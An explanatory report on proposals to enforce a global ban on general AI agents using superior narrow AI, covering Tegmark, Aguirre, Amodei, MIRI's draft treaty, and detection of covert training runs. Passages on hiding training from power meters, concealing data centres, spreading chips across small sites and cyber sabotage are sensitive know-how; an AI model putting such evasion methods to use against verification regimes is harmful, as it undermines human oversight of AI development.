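# Enforcing a worldwide ban on general AI agents through superior narrow AI

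## What is the proposal, and who has argued for it?

A general agent is an AI system that pursues goals on its own initiative across many kinds of task. A narrow tool does only one kind of task, such as reading satellite images. Since 2024, researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed several plans for governments to stop the development of general agents, or the most powerful ones, while keeping specialised AI legal. The plans differ in reach and wording, but the simplest version bans the development of general agents worldwide and allows narrow tools.

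A worldwide ban on general AI agents needs a state or coalition to detect violations and stop them. One candidate is whichever has the world's best narrow AI tools. The argument is that with better satellite analysis, cyber tools and weapons than anyone else, it could find a hidden project, shut it down and deter the next one. Much of the proposal's appeal is that the enforcer could do this without breaking the ban by building a general agent itself.

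### What counts as a tool

The ban depends on distinguishing agents from tools, and two physicists have drawn that line in slightly different places. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, defines tool AI in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". He excludes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level, only because nobody yet knows how to control it. He would let a company that learned how to control AGI sell it after meeting a numerical safety standard, much as a drug firm can sell a medicine after approval. For comparison, he cites the failure rate of jet engines, which is below 0.0001% per hour.

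Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence, with AGI combining all three. Autonomy is the ability to carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Generality is breadth, including competence at tasks the system was not deliberately trained to do. Intelligence is performance at the level of human experts on whatever the system does best. A self-driving car is strong in autonomy but not in generality. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence but not in generality, and the language model GPT-4 is strong only in generality.

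Aguirre's rules are stricter the more of the three properties a system is strong in. Developers may freely train a system that is strong in one, though they may need approval to release it. For a system strong in two, they must register the training run, pass independent audits and win approval for a safety case, which is a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. For a system strong in all three, they need approval before training starts, and before release they must provide guarantees that include a kill switch nobody can remove. Aguirre would also prohibit any model that uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of calculations) in training, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in operation, until an international agreement lifts the cap.

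Aguirre and Tegmark disagree about how to treat a general model that its developers can control, though by less than their definitions suggest. *Engineering the future*, the chapter on tools in Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, allows systems that are "quite general and powerful" as long as people have guaranteed control over them, which means having an estimate of the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Tegmark would ask for much the same, but he would then count the model as a tool and judge it like any other product. Under Aguirre's tiers, the developer would have to register the model and submit to audits because of its breadth and competence alone, and if training had taken more than 10²⁷ FLOP, no proof of control from one developer would make the model lawful.

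Aguirre favors the cap because he wants limits that outsiders can verify. An inspector can count calculations far more easily than she can establish that someone has a system under control. An enforcer using Tegmark's definition would have to take a suspect's word about control or find a way to test it.

Neither account of tool AI exactly matches the narrow tool. A language model that translates, writes code and answers legal questions could count as tool AI for both men, but it does too many kinds of task to be a narrow tool. It is also not a general agent, because it does not pursue goals on its own initiative, so the ban would not cover it. However, Tegmark expects the first AGI to be a hybrid that combines a language model with long-term memory, databases and other software, and people could build much of that starting from a lawful model. An enforcer would therefore have to monitor what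 people attach to permitted systems as well as what they train.

The enforcer's own tools raise a related difficulty. Software that breaks into networks unaided, or a drone fleet that picks its own route to a target, is highly autonomous and may well be highly intelligent. Aguirre would put such systems in the tier that requires registration, audits and a safety case. An enforcer's best tools would therefore differ from the systems it prohibits only in lacking generality.

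### The argument in seven premises

Narrow-tool dominance is a clear lead over all rivals in the narrow tools that matter for intelligence, cyber operations and military force. It falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough to achieve complete world domination. That degree of superiority would let a state impose a ban on anyone without allies or consent. A state with only narrow-tool dominance might locate a rival's data centres, and even disable some of them, but it would still face that rival's nuclear weapons and trade retaliation. It therefore needs other governments to comply, and it has to worry about losing its lead.

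Aguirre uses the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" only to describe a fear that drives the AI race. He argues that great powers will not stand by while an adversary develops a technology that might confer such an advantage. A government that cannot tell how much another state's narrow AI tools can do could have the same fear about them.

Spelled out, the case for enforcement by the holder of the best narrow tools has seven premises.

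1. The ban is worth enforcing, because the world is better off without general agents, or without the ones that the ban covers.
2. Superior narrow tools can find violations, including a covert project, which is an attempt to build a general agent that the enforcer does not know about.
3. Superior narrow tools can stop the violations that the enforcer finds, by sabotage, by threat or by force.
4. The holder of the tools would bear the cost of enforcement, and other states would comply.
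5. Enforcement would be lawful, and other states would have reason to regard it as legitimate.
6. Someone or something can restrain the holder from turning its position to other ends.
7. The ban can outlast the holder's technological lead.

Premise 1 is an assumption throughout. People who think that general agents are safe, or that their benefits outweigh the danger, will reject the argument there, and the other six premises give them no reason to reconsider. Even people who want a ban can dispute those six. If each of the six had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 26%.

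Some of the premises are in tension. A larger lead in narrow AI makes it more plausible that the enforcer can stop a violator (premise 3), but less plausible that anyone can restrain the enforcer (premise 6). With a modest lead, the enforcer would be easier to restrain, but a large state could defy it, and rivals might catch up within a few years. The whole argument therefore requires a lead large enough to stop a determined government from building a general agent, but too small to let the enforcer ignore everyone else.

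Only premises 2 and 3 concern what narrow tools can do. A state could accept the other premises and enforce the ban by different means, such as its control over the supply of advanced chips. Most writers who come close to the argument accept those other premises but propose enforcing the ban without narrow tools.

### Where the parts come from

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known argument that one bloc should use a technological lead to set the terms for everyone. Amodei called this an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would seek "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one) on powerful AI" by securing its own supply chain, scaling quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the "stick")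 and offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that support it (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they did better by accepting the same bargain than by competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand for good.

Amodei's entente plan provides a mechanism for premise 4, in which other states comply because resistance is hopeless and membership benefits them. This is close to hegemonic stability theory, which claims that international order is more likely when one state is strong enough to supply and enforce it. But the plan does not include a ban. The coalition wins by building powerful AI faster than anyone else, and Tegmark reads the phrase about scaling quickly as code for racing to AGI. Amodei called the plan his current guess and conceded that it would take extraordinarily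 wise decisions about the balance between carrot and stick. According to The Decoder, his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, has since argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This partly answers the question of restraint in premise 6, but it relies on the coalition restraining itself.

Tegmark wrote *The Hopium Wars* as a reply to the entente. He argued that if the West races, China will race too, and both will cut corners on safety. An ordinary arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race, which both sides lose as soon as either finishes, because he thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it. He identifies control as the crux. Defenders of the entente agree with him that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but they predict that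 they will keep control of theirs. The two sides also differ in how much weight they give to the alternative to racing. Amodei finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", and someone who shares that judgement may accept a risk of losing control to avoid it.

Tegmark's own plan has three steps. Each country develops tool AI as fast as it can and adopts national safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI stays off the market, and developers may not build versions they might fail to control, until someone can give quantitative guarantees. Once the United States and China have each done this, they harmonise their standards and join in "strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit", so that AI companies cannot escape to countries with weak or corrupt governments. Tegmark is explicit about coercion, but the enforcers are two rivals acting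 together, and he does not explain what the strong-arming would consist of. No one polices the United States and China themselves. They comply because both believe that AGI would escape its makers, and the plan does not say what would happen if either government stopped believing this.

A month or so later, Tegmark came closer to linking tool AI to one country's lead. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, responded that the United States should build "game-changing Tool AI" that strengthens its defence, among other things, and so reinforces American leadership "for generations to come". This is something like narrow-tool dominance as a national goal. It fits poorly with the joint enforcement with China that he had just proposed, and he did not suggest using the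 lead to police anyone.

Aguirre relies mainly on agreement. At least China and the United States must each decide, for their own reasons, not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A treaty with verification follows, under an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. His worked example still begins with pressure. The US executive asks every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses American-made chips to halt training runs above the cap, and tells other governments that it may lift the pause if they do not follow. Signatories later use export controls to keep high-end hardware from states that stay out. They have this leverage because few firms can make advanced chips. Narrow tools play a supporting role, since Aguirre expects them to help people govern powerful AI, and he wants a national programme for secure chips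 and provably secure software. He also concedes, in a footnote, that efforts to stop major powers from developing a technology they strongly want have a poor record. This counts against premises 3 and 4 in the most important case, where the violator is a great power.

The closest match to the whole argument is Andrea Miotti's September 2026 opinion piece for the British broadcaster LBC, *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for such a ban, rejects a global regulator and calls for a coalition of strong countries that bans superintelligence at home and makes sure nobody else builds it. The coalition would seek bilateral agreements, back them with "credible deterrence" and verify them through the West's control of chips and computing power, while AI development for defence and competitiveness continued. The piece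 includes premises 1 and 4 and an enforcer prepared to make threats, but it does not claim that superior narrow AI would enforce the ban. It also does not address who would authorise the deterrence, who would restrain the coalition, or what would happen once China could make its own chips.

AI safety writers also discuss a related but more drastic idea, the pivotal act, which is a single action that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. Whether narrow tools could be used to carry one out is disputed. Like these plans, it rests on the hope that one actor can end the danger for everyone, but it happens once, whereas a ban has to be enforced for as long as it lasts.

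None of these writers defends all seven premises. Amodei contributes military superiority and shared benefits; Tegmark, developing tools at full speed and putting pressure on third countries; Aguirre, the prohibition and its thresholds; and Miotti, the coalition that bans at home and deters abroad. An objection to the combined argument may therefore not apply to any one writer's position. For example, Tegmark can reject a single enforcer, and Amodei can reject the ban, without contradicting anything they have written.

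### The position in December 2026

No worldwide ban exists, but legislators in two countries have proposed national bans that include international measures. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would monitor frontier systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would also commit the United States to seek agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles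 Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders told the AP that avoiding the most dangerous forms of AI would require cooperation with China, and compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev.

The British counterpart is a private member's bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) says the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban superintelligence outright, restrict its "precursors", meaning the resources that could go into building it, and have the government work towards an international prohibition. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime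 minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government replied that it was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November. Bills of this type rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes this one as unlikely to get much further without government support.

Neither bill draws its line between general agents and narrow tools. Under one part of Sanders and Casar's definition, a system is superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. That test does not require autonomy, so the ban could cover a system that only answers questions. Sobel's definition covers AI that could seriously damage British security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert the human authorities responsible. A single-purpose program for breaking into government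 networks might qualify, and an enforcer would want such programs.

Governments have held talks and reached one unwritten understanding. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI of every kind, whereas the two bills use it for a class of system that they would prohibit.

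Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In remarks reported by Reuters (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times), he spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another of "no major military operation" without a person involved, which is a much weaker promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it. VOA, the US international broadcaster, found no mention of it in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese state agency Xinhua described Xi's position more broadly, reporting that he told Trump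 the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026).

A rule about human involvement in military decisions would govern how armies use AI, but it would not stop anyone from developing a general agent or change the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the race.

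Trump has told reporters that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to an Epoch Times report by Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. VOA reports that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". At the White House after the summit, he said "Whoever wins SI wins", which is close to a belief in decisive strategic advantage. Bessent's answer to dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Those laboratories build general systems, so the United States, which has the strongest claim to the enforcer's role, is seeking its lead in the technology that the ban would prohibit. It also wants a lead in military tools. On 30 September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the armed forces' AI and drone capabilities.

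## What must an enforcer detect, and can narrow AI detect it?

Premise 2 holds that superior narrow tools can find violations of the ban, including covert projects. Testing it requires a list of possible violations and evidence of how reliably each can be found. The most detailed list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty aims to stop superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would leave today's general models in use, so it forbids less than the ban does, but an enforcer of either would have to watch the same chips, buildings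 and researchers.

### How the MIRI agreement works

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³. Developers could do any training run below 10²² FLOP without reporting it. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors.

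These limits are low. Aguirre's proposed cap is a thousand times higher, and training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can already download, took roughly four and five times the permitted maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation each year. They also presume, in the treaty's definitions, that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so an enforcer would have to prove how large a training run was, but not what it was for.

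Enforcing a limit on calculations requires knowing where the chips are. Intelligence agencies and police in the member countries would locate existing AI chips by combining supply records, mandatory reports, electricity data and tips from insiders. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few firms can make them. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used as a unit of computing power, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²², where monitoring should begin, so a developer could commit small violations on unmonitored hardware.

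Inspectors in the monitored facilities would first check whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one (inference). They would have continuous physical access at the start, and would later rely more on tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips.

Limits on computation do not stop anyone from finding better algorithms, so Scher and colleagues would also forbid research that advances frontier AI or undermines verification. They would exempt AI for specific applications, such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. A government that suspected an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection, which Scher and colleagues take from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty's Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, approves these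 inspections. It takes its proactive decisions by consensus, so either government could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

These measures are for finding secret violations. For open defiance, and for states that never join, Scher and colleagues propose escalating responses. Members begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and they withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from outsiders. If a state or group keeps working towards superintelligence, members may turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Scher and colleagues compare this with past interventions against states that broke arms-control agreements. All of these responses depend on someone first establishing that a violation is under way.

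### An oversized run at a declared site

The operator of a declared data centre might tell inspectors that it only runs existing models, then use it to train a new one. Training is visible in the site's power draw, which rises and falls regularly, about once a second, as the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results. Power draw has no such rhythm when the chips are answering users' questions, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

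*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a whole facility's power supply can detect the rhythm of AI training. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links clog, so the paper uses a method from sonar that follows a signal as its frequency changes. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

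They then tried eight ways of hiding the run. Only one worked: varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree. It concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this method also increased the computation needed to train a model to the same standard by 93% to 267%.

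The power data came from a simulation, and nobody has yet repeated the test on a large working data centre. The detector responds to the rhythm of the load, so other loads with a similar cycle also set it off. It cannot distinguish a model for driving cars from a general agent. Kimpson and colleagues report that a detector using chips' own activity readings identified training with 98.2% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 43% to 87% on the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them. That detector also depends on readings from hardware that the operator controls, whereas inspectors can seal a power meter on the incoming cable.

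Inspectors could also check what leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries data in or out and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and check it. An operator might still train a forbidden model in secret, but would struggle to send it out over the wires without leaving a record.

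Both methods need equipment at the site, and therefore the host government's consent. With that consent, an inspector needs only a modest meter and a published algorithm. Access helps an enforcer detect this kind of violation much more than a technological lead does, because even the best narrow tools need readings to analyse.

### A hidden data centre

A covert project would more probably use an undeclared building. Large data centres are hard to disguise because nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. In satellite images, the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building is the main clue.

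*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how cooling equipment becomes a weaker clue as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Few buildings that small have a cooling tower, so the site stands out. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled chillers as hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container, with air-conditioning units of a kind that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

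Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence on error rates is an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. They warn that the 10 MW boundary rests on this one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Heat measurements point to a similar scale. The Pulitzer Center reports that journalists at Amenaza Roboto detected the heat of a data centre of at most 12 MW in images from Landsat, a public American satellite programme. Landsat's thermal sensor has a resolution of 100 metres, which standard processing can sharpen to 30. The imaging company SatVu told DataCentreNews UK that its thermal images resolve 3.5 metres by day and night, which could help with smaller buildings. That is a vendor's claim, and it covers only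 sharpness, not how many hidden sites an enforcer would find.

Satellite images are better for checking claims about a data centre than for measuring its power. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements did not match satellite images in two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps large data centres from imagery and permits, estimates a site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. TechSpot reports that these estimates may be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

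The importance of the 10 MW boundary depends on the threshold the enforcer has to police. The table gives the shortest time a hidden site would need to exceed each limit, MIRI's and Aguirre's, if every chip ran at its full rated speed. At half speed, which is more realistic, the times double.

| H100 chips | Power | What shows from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI) | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP (Aguirre) |
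|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 130 MW | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |

Only a visibly large site could break Aguirre's cap within a few years. A site with 1,000 chips could break MIRI's in two to four weeks, and no published method reliably finds sites that small. Scher and colleagues set MIRI's threshold low as a margin of safety, so the enforcer would have to find much smaller sites.

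A government could also hide a site from the methods that detect large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s if the operator took care to conceal them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect satellite images and inspections to work poorly against data centres that are underwater, or otherwise well hidden and closely guarded. Electricity records would not expose an operator who generated the power on site. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can already supply. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), no single kind of sensor would prevent concealment underwater,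 though several together would make it much harder.

An enforcer can also look for the chips instead of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Some of the missing chips have certainly been smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

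The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China together could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The estimate assumes that both governments take part and that chip companies hand over their customer records, so an enforcer without its rival's cooperation would do worse. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's stock at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The missing 1.5% of that would be equivalent to 27,000 to 72,000 H100s, which could pass MIRI's threshold within a day. However, the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with so little hardware would need more than a decade to reach a decisive strategic advantage. If that is right, an enforcer could miss a breach of the threshold and still have years to find the project before it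 became dangerous.

Better narrow AI would probably help most with tracing chips. Shipping declarations, company registrations, payments, serial numbers and orders for electrical transformers or cooling equipment are scattered among thousands of firms and agencies, and software could compare far more of them than human analysts can. But it would depend on records that suspects have reason to falsify. In written testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen described a press investigation which found that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers.

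### How many alarms would be real?

Even a very accurate detector will mostly produce false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose an enforcer has a list of 10,000 candidate sites, 5 of which house covert projects. Its detector flags 99% of the real projects and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent sites. The enforcer will probably flag all 5 projects along with about 100 innocent sites, so fewer than 5% of its alarms will be real.

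A list of 10,000 is realistic for small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. If the enforcer had to check only 1,000 large sites, about a third of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector in the example is also far better than any detector researchers have shown to work on small sites.

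Suppose the enforcer adds an equally accurate detector whose errors are independent of the first's, and acts only when both raise an alarm. About 4.9 of the 5 projects and about 1 innocent site would set off both, so 83% of these joint alarms would be real. However, the chance of missing any given project would rise from 1% to 2%. A single detector would do as well if purchase records cut the list of candidates to 100 without losing any of the 5 projects, since 84% of its alarms would then be real.

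How much a second detector helps depends on whether its errors are independent of the first one's, which is hard to achieve. Pictures of cooling equipment, heat measurements and electricity records all show the same thing, that a building uses a great deal of power around the clock. A cryptocurrency mine does too, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States alone. If the second detector repeated even half of the first one's false alarms, only 9% of alarms would be real, compared with 83% if the errors were independent.

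Different detectors can also miss the same site. A data centre in a disused mine with its own generator may escape both satellites and electricity records, and a government that knows how the enforcer searches will look for a weakness that several methods share. The best combinations use unrelated kinds of evidence, such as a heat signature, a gap in chip sales records and a report from someone who works there. MIRI relies on a similar mixture of supplier audits, satellite and power analysis, inspections and whistleblowers to answer the objection that states would cheat.

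If the host government cooperates, false alarms are tolerable, because inspectors can visit all 105 flagged sites and clear the 100 innocent ones. If it refuses, the enforcer has to decide what to do based on the alarm. An enforcer that sabotaged every flagged site would attack about 20 innocent sites for each covert project.

False alarms also weaken an argument that imperfect detection is good enough. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for being caught exceeds the expected gain, and a single mistake is enough to expose a cheat who needs secrecy. That is a good reason to use several overlapping methods, but it assumes that an alarm is as good as proof. If most alarms are false, a guilty government can dismiss a true one as another error. A government might also accept a very high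 chance of being caught if it believed a general agent would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could avoid large buildings by spreading its chips across many small sites. A covert project with 1,000 H100s could place them in 63 locations with no more than 16 in each. Each location would draw about 20 kilowatts and, taken alone, would have few enough chips that MIRI's rules would not require them to be in a monitored facility. The project would still break those rules, because Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, wherever they are. But no single site would look unusual in satellite images or to an electricity company.

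Training a model across many sites leaves traces in purchases and network traffic. A thousand H100s cost about $30 million at 2025 prices, and someone has to buy them and ship them to dozens of addresses. The sites must also keep exchanging updates to the model. Encryption hides the content of those messages but not their timing and volume, so an enforcer with access to the networks could look for groups of addresses that exchange large amounts of data at the same times. Narrow AI tools suit both searches because each requires finding a faint pattern in a very large set of records.

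MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that an evader would be "highly unlikely" to keep such an operation secret from an enforcer that combines several methods. MIRI is defending its own proposed agreement here, which assumes that member states track chips and share information. An enforcer outside the country where the training takes place would need to tap that country's networks and obtain its commercial records. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about the trend, because new training methods need less communication between sites, which leaves less traffic to detect.

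### Forbidden research

A better algorithm can be as useful as more chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. They also cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut this computation by a factor of about seven. They would therefore restrict research as well as training, although they call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea".

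Enforcers can't detect research on algorithms by its heat. A group can develop an idea on paper and test it in runs far below 10²² FLOP, which nobody has to report. But the research does leave human evidence, such as drafts, messages, salaries, job changes and colleagues who know about it. Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that few people have the necessary skills, thousands or tens of thousands by their estimate. Governments could interview these people, monitor where they work and reward those who report violations. If a group tried to use a secret discovery in an approved training run, inspectors might also notice a technique that was not on the list.

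Software could follow publications, hiring and intercepted messages at a scale that human analysts could not, but it would also flag innocent people. If 20 out of 20,000 researchers were breaking the rules, a detector as good as the one in the earlier example would flag about 20 guilty researchers and 200 innocent ones, and no one has demonstrated a detector that good. The software also might not be a narrow tool. To recognise a forbidden idea in a private conversation, it would have to understand technical arguments in many languages and fields, which is closer to what a broad language model does. The ban would permit such a model, but a lead in narrow tools would not give the enforcer one.

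### A released model made more agentic

The violation that leaves the least trace is building an agent from a general model that is already public. A developer downloads the model and adds a program that lets it choose its own next step, making the kind of hybrid that Tegmark expects. The result may be a general agent, but no compute threshold applies because no training has taken place. The developer can do this alone, without a large data centre or unusual purchases.

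The MIRI agreement does not cover this case. Scher and colleagues exclude from their definition of frontier methods any technique, such as prompting, that does not change a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. A developer who wanted to change the parameters could train the downloaded model further on 16 H100s outside any monitored facility. At full speed, the chips would take about ten weeks to reach 10²³ FLOP, the most the agreement allows for an existing model.

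This gap follows from the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run, because after that governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. The ban covers general agents however people make them, so it would need those controls from the first day if the models already in circulation, which nobody can recall, are good enough to build on. An enforcer might notice an agent built on one of these models from its behaviour online, or hear about it from someone who knew the developer, but either way the agent would probably already be running.

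## Can narrow tools stop a violator?

Suppose the enforcer has found a covert project and is sure it is not a false alarm. Premise 3 is that superior narrow tools can then stop the project through sabotage, threats or force. AI helps much more with some of these methods than with others, and nearly all of them work less well against a state with nuclear weapons.

### Denying chips and switching them off

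The mildest step is to stop selling the violator chips and the machines that make them. Narrow AI can help trace smuggled chips, but this step still depends on laws, customs officers and allied governments willing to lose sales.

Denial also leaves the violator with the chips it already has. Even by ChinaTalk's lower estimate of its stock, China could pass Aguirre's cap in about a week if it ran all its chips at full speed on one training run. Against a country with a few thousand chips and no factories, denial alone might be enough. Nuclear weapons matter little here, because a government is unlikely to answer a refused export with a nuclear threat. A large country could, however, withhold its own exports.

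Manufacturers could build some chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a coded permission. The enforcer could then shut down a project remotely by withholding that permission. This relies on cryptography and on manufacturers agreeing to install the lock before sale, so the enforcer does not need a lead in AI. Narrow tools could search the lock's design for flaws, but the violator could use similar tools to find a way around it. A larger problem is that millions of chips are already in use, and nobody can add a tamper-resistant lock to them remotely. A government that expected a shutdown would also try to buy its chips elsewhere. If the violator were a nuclear power whose banks and hospitals ran on the same chips, it might treat a mass shutdown as an attack.

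### Cyber disruption

Hacking a project's computers could interrupt training, damage equipment or destroy records. It need not kill anyone, and the enforcer can deny responsibility, which makes it attractive against a state too dangerous to bomb. Narrow AI could help the enforcer find security weaknesses and analyze copied data faster. But a covert project would probably keep its most important machines off the public internet, so the enforcer might still need an insider or a compromised supplier.

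The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Estimates of the delay it caused ranged from very little to about two years. Iran replaced the damaged machines and later ran more centrifuges than before. Once the victim of cyber sabotage understands what happened, it usually repairs the damage and fixes the vulnerability, and the enforcer has to find another.

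Interrupting a training run would probably harm the violator less than Stuxnet harmed Iran. Developers save copies of a model during training so they can resume after a hardware failure. An enforcer would have to destroy the copies as well, or keep interrupting the run.

If officials in a nuclear-armed state discovered an intruder in a military data centre, they could not easily tell whether the aim was to stop an AI project or to disable their weapons before a war. To avoid being misread, the enforcer would have to stay away from anything connected to nuclear forces, and a government that knew this could put its AI project there.

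### Air strikes and the record of attacks on nuclear programmes

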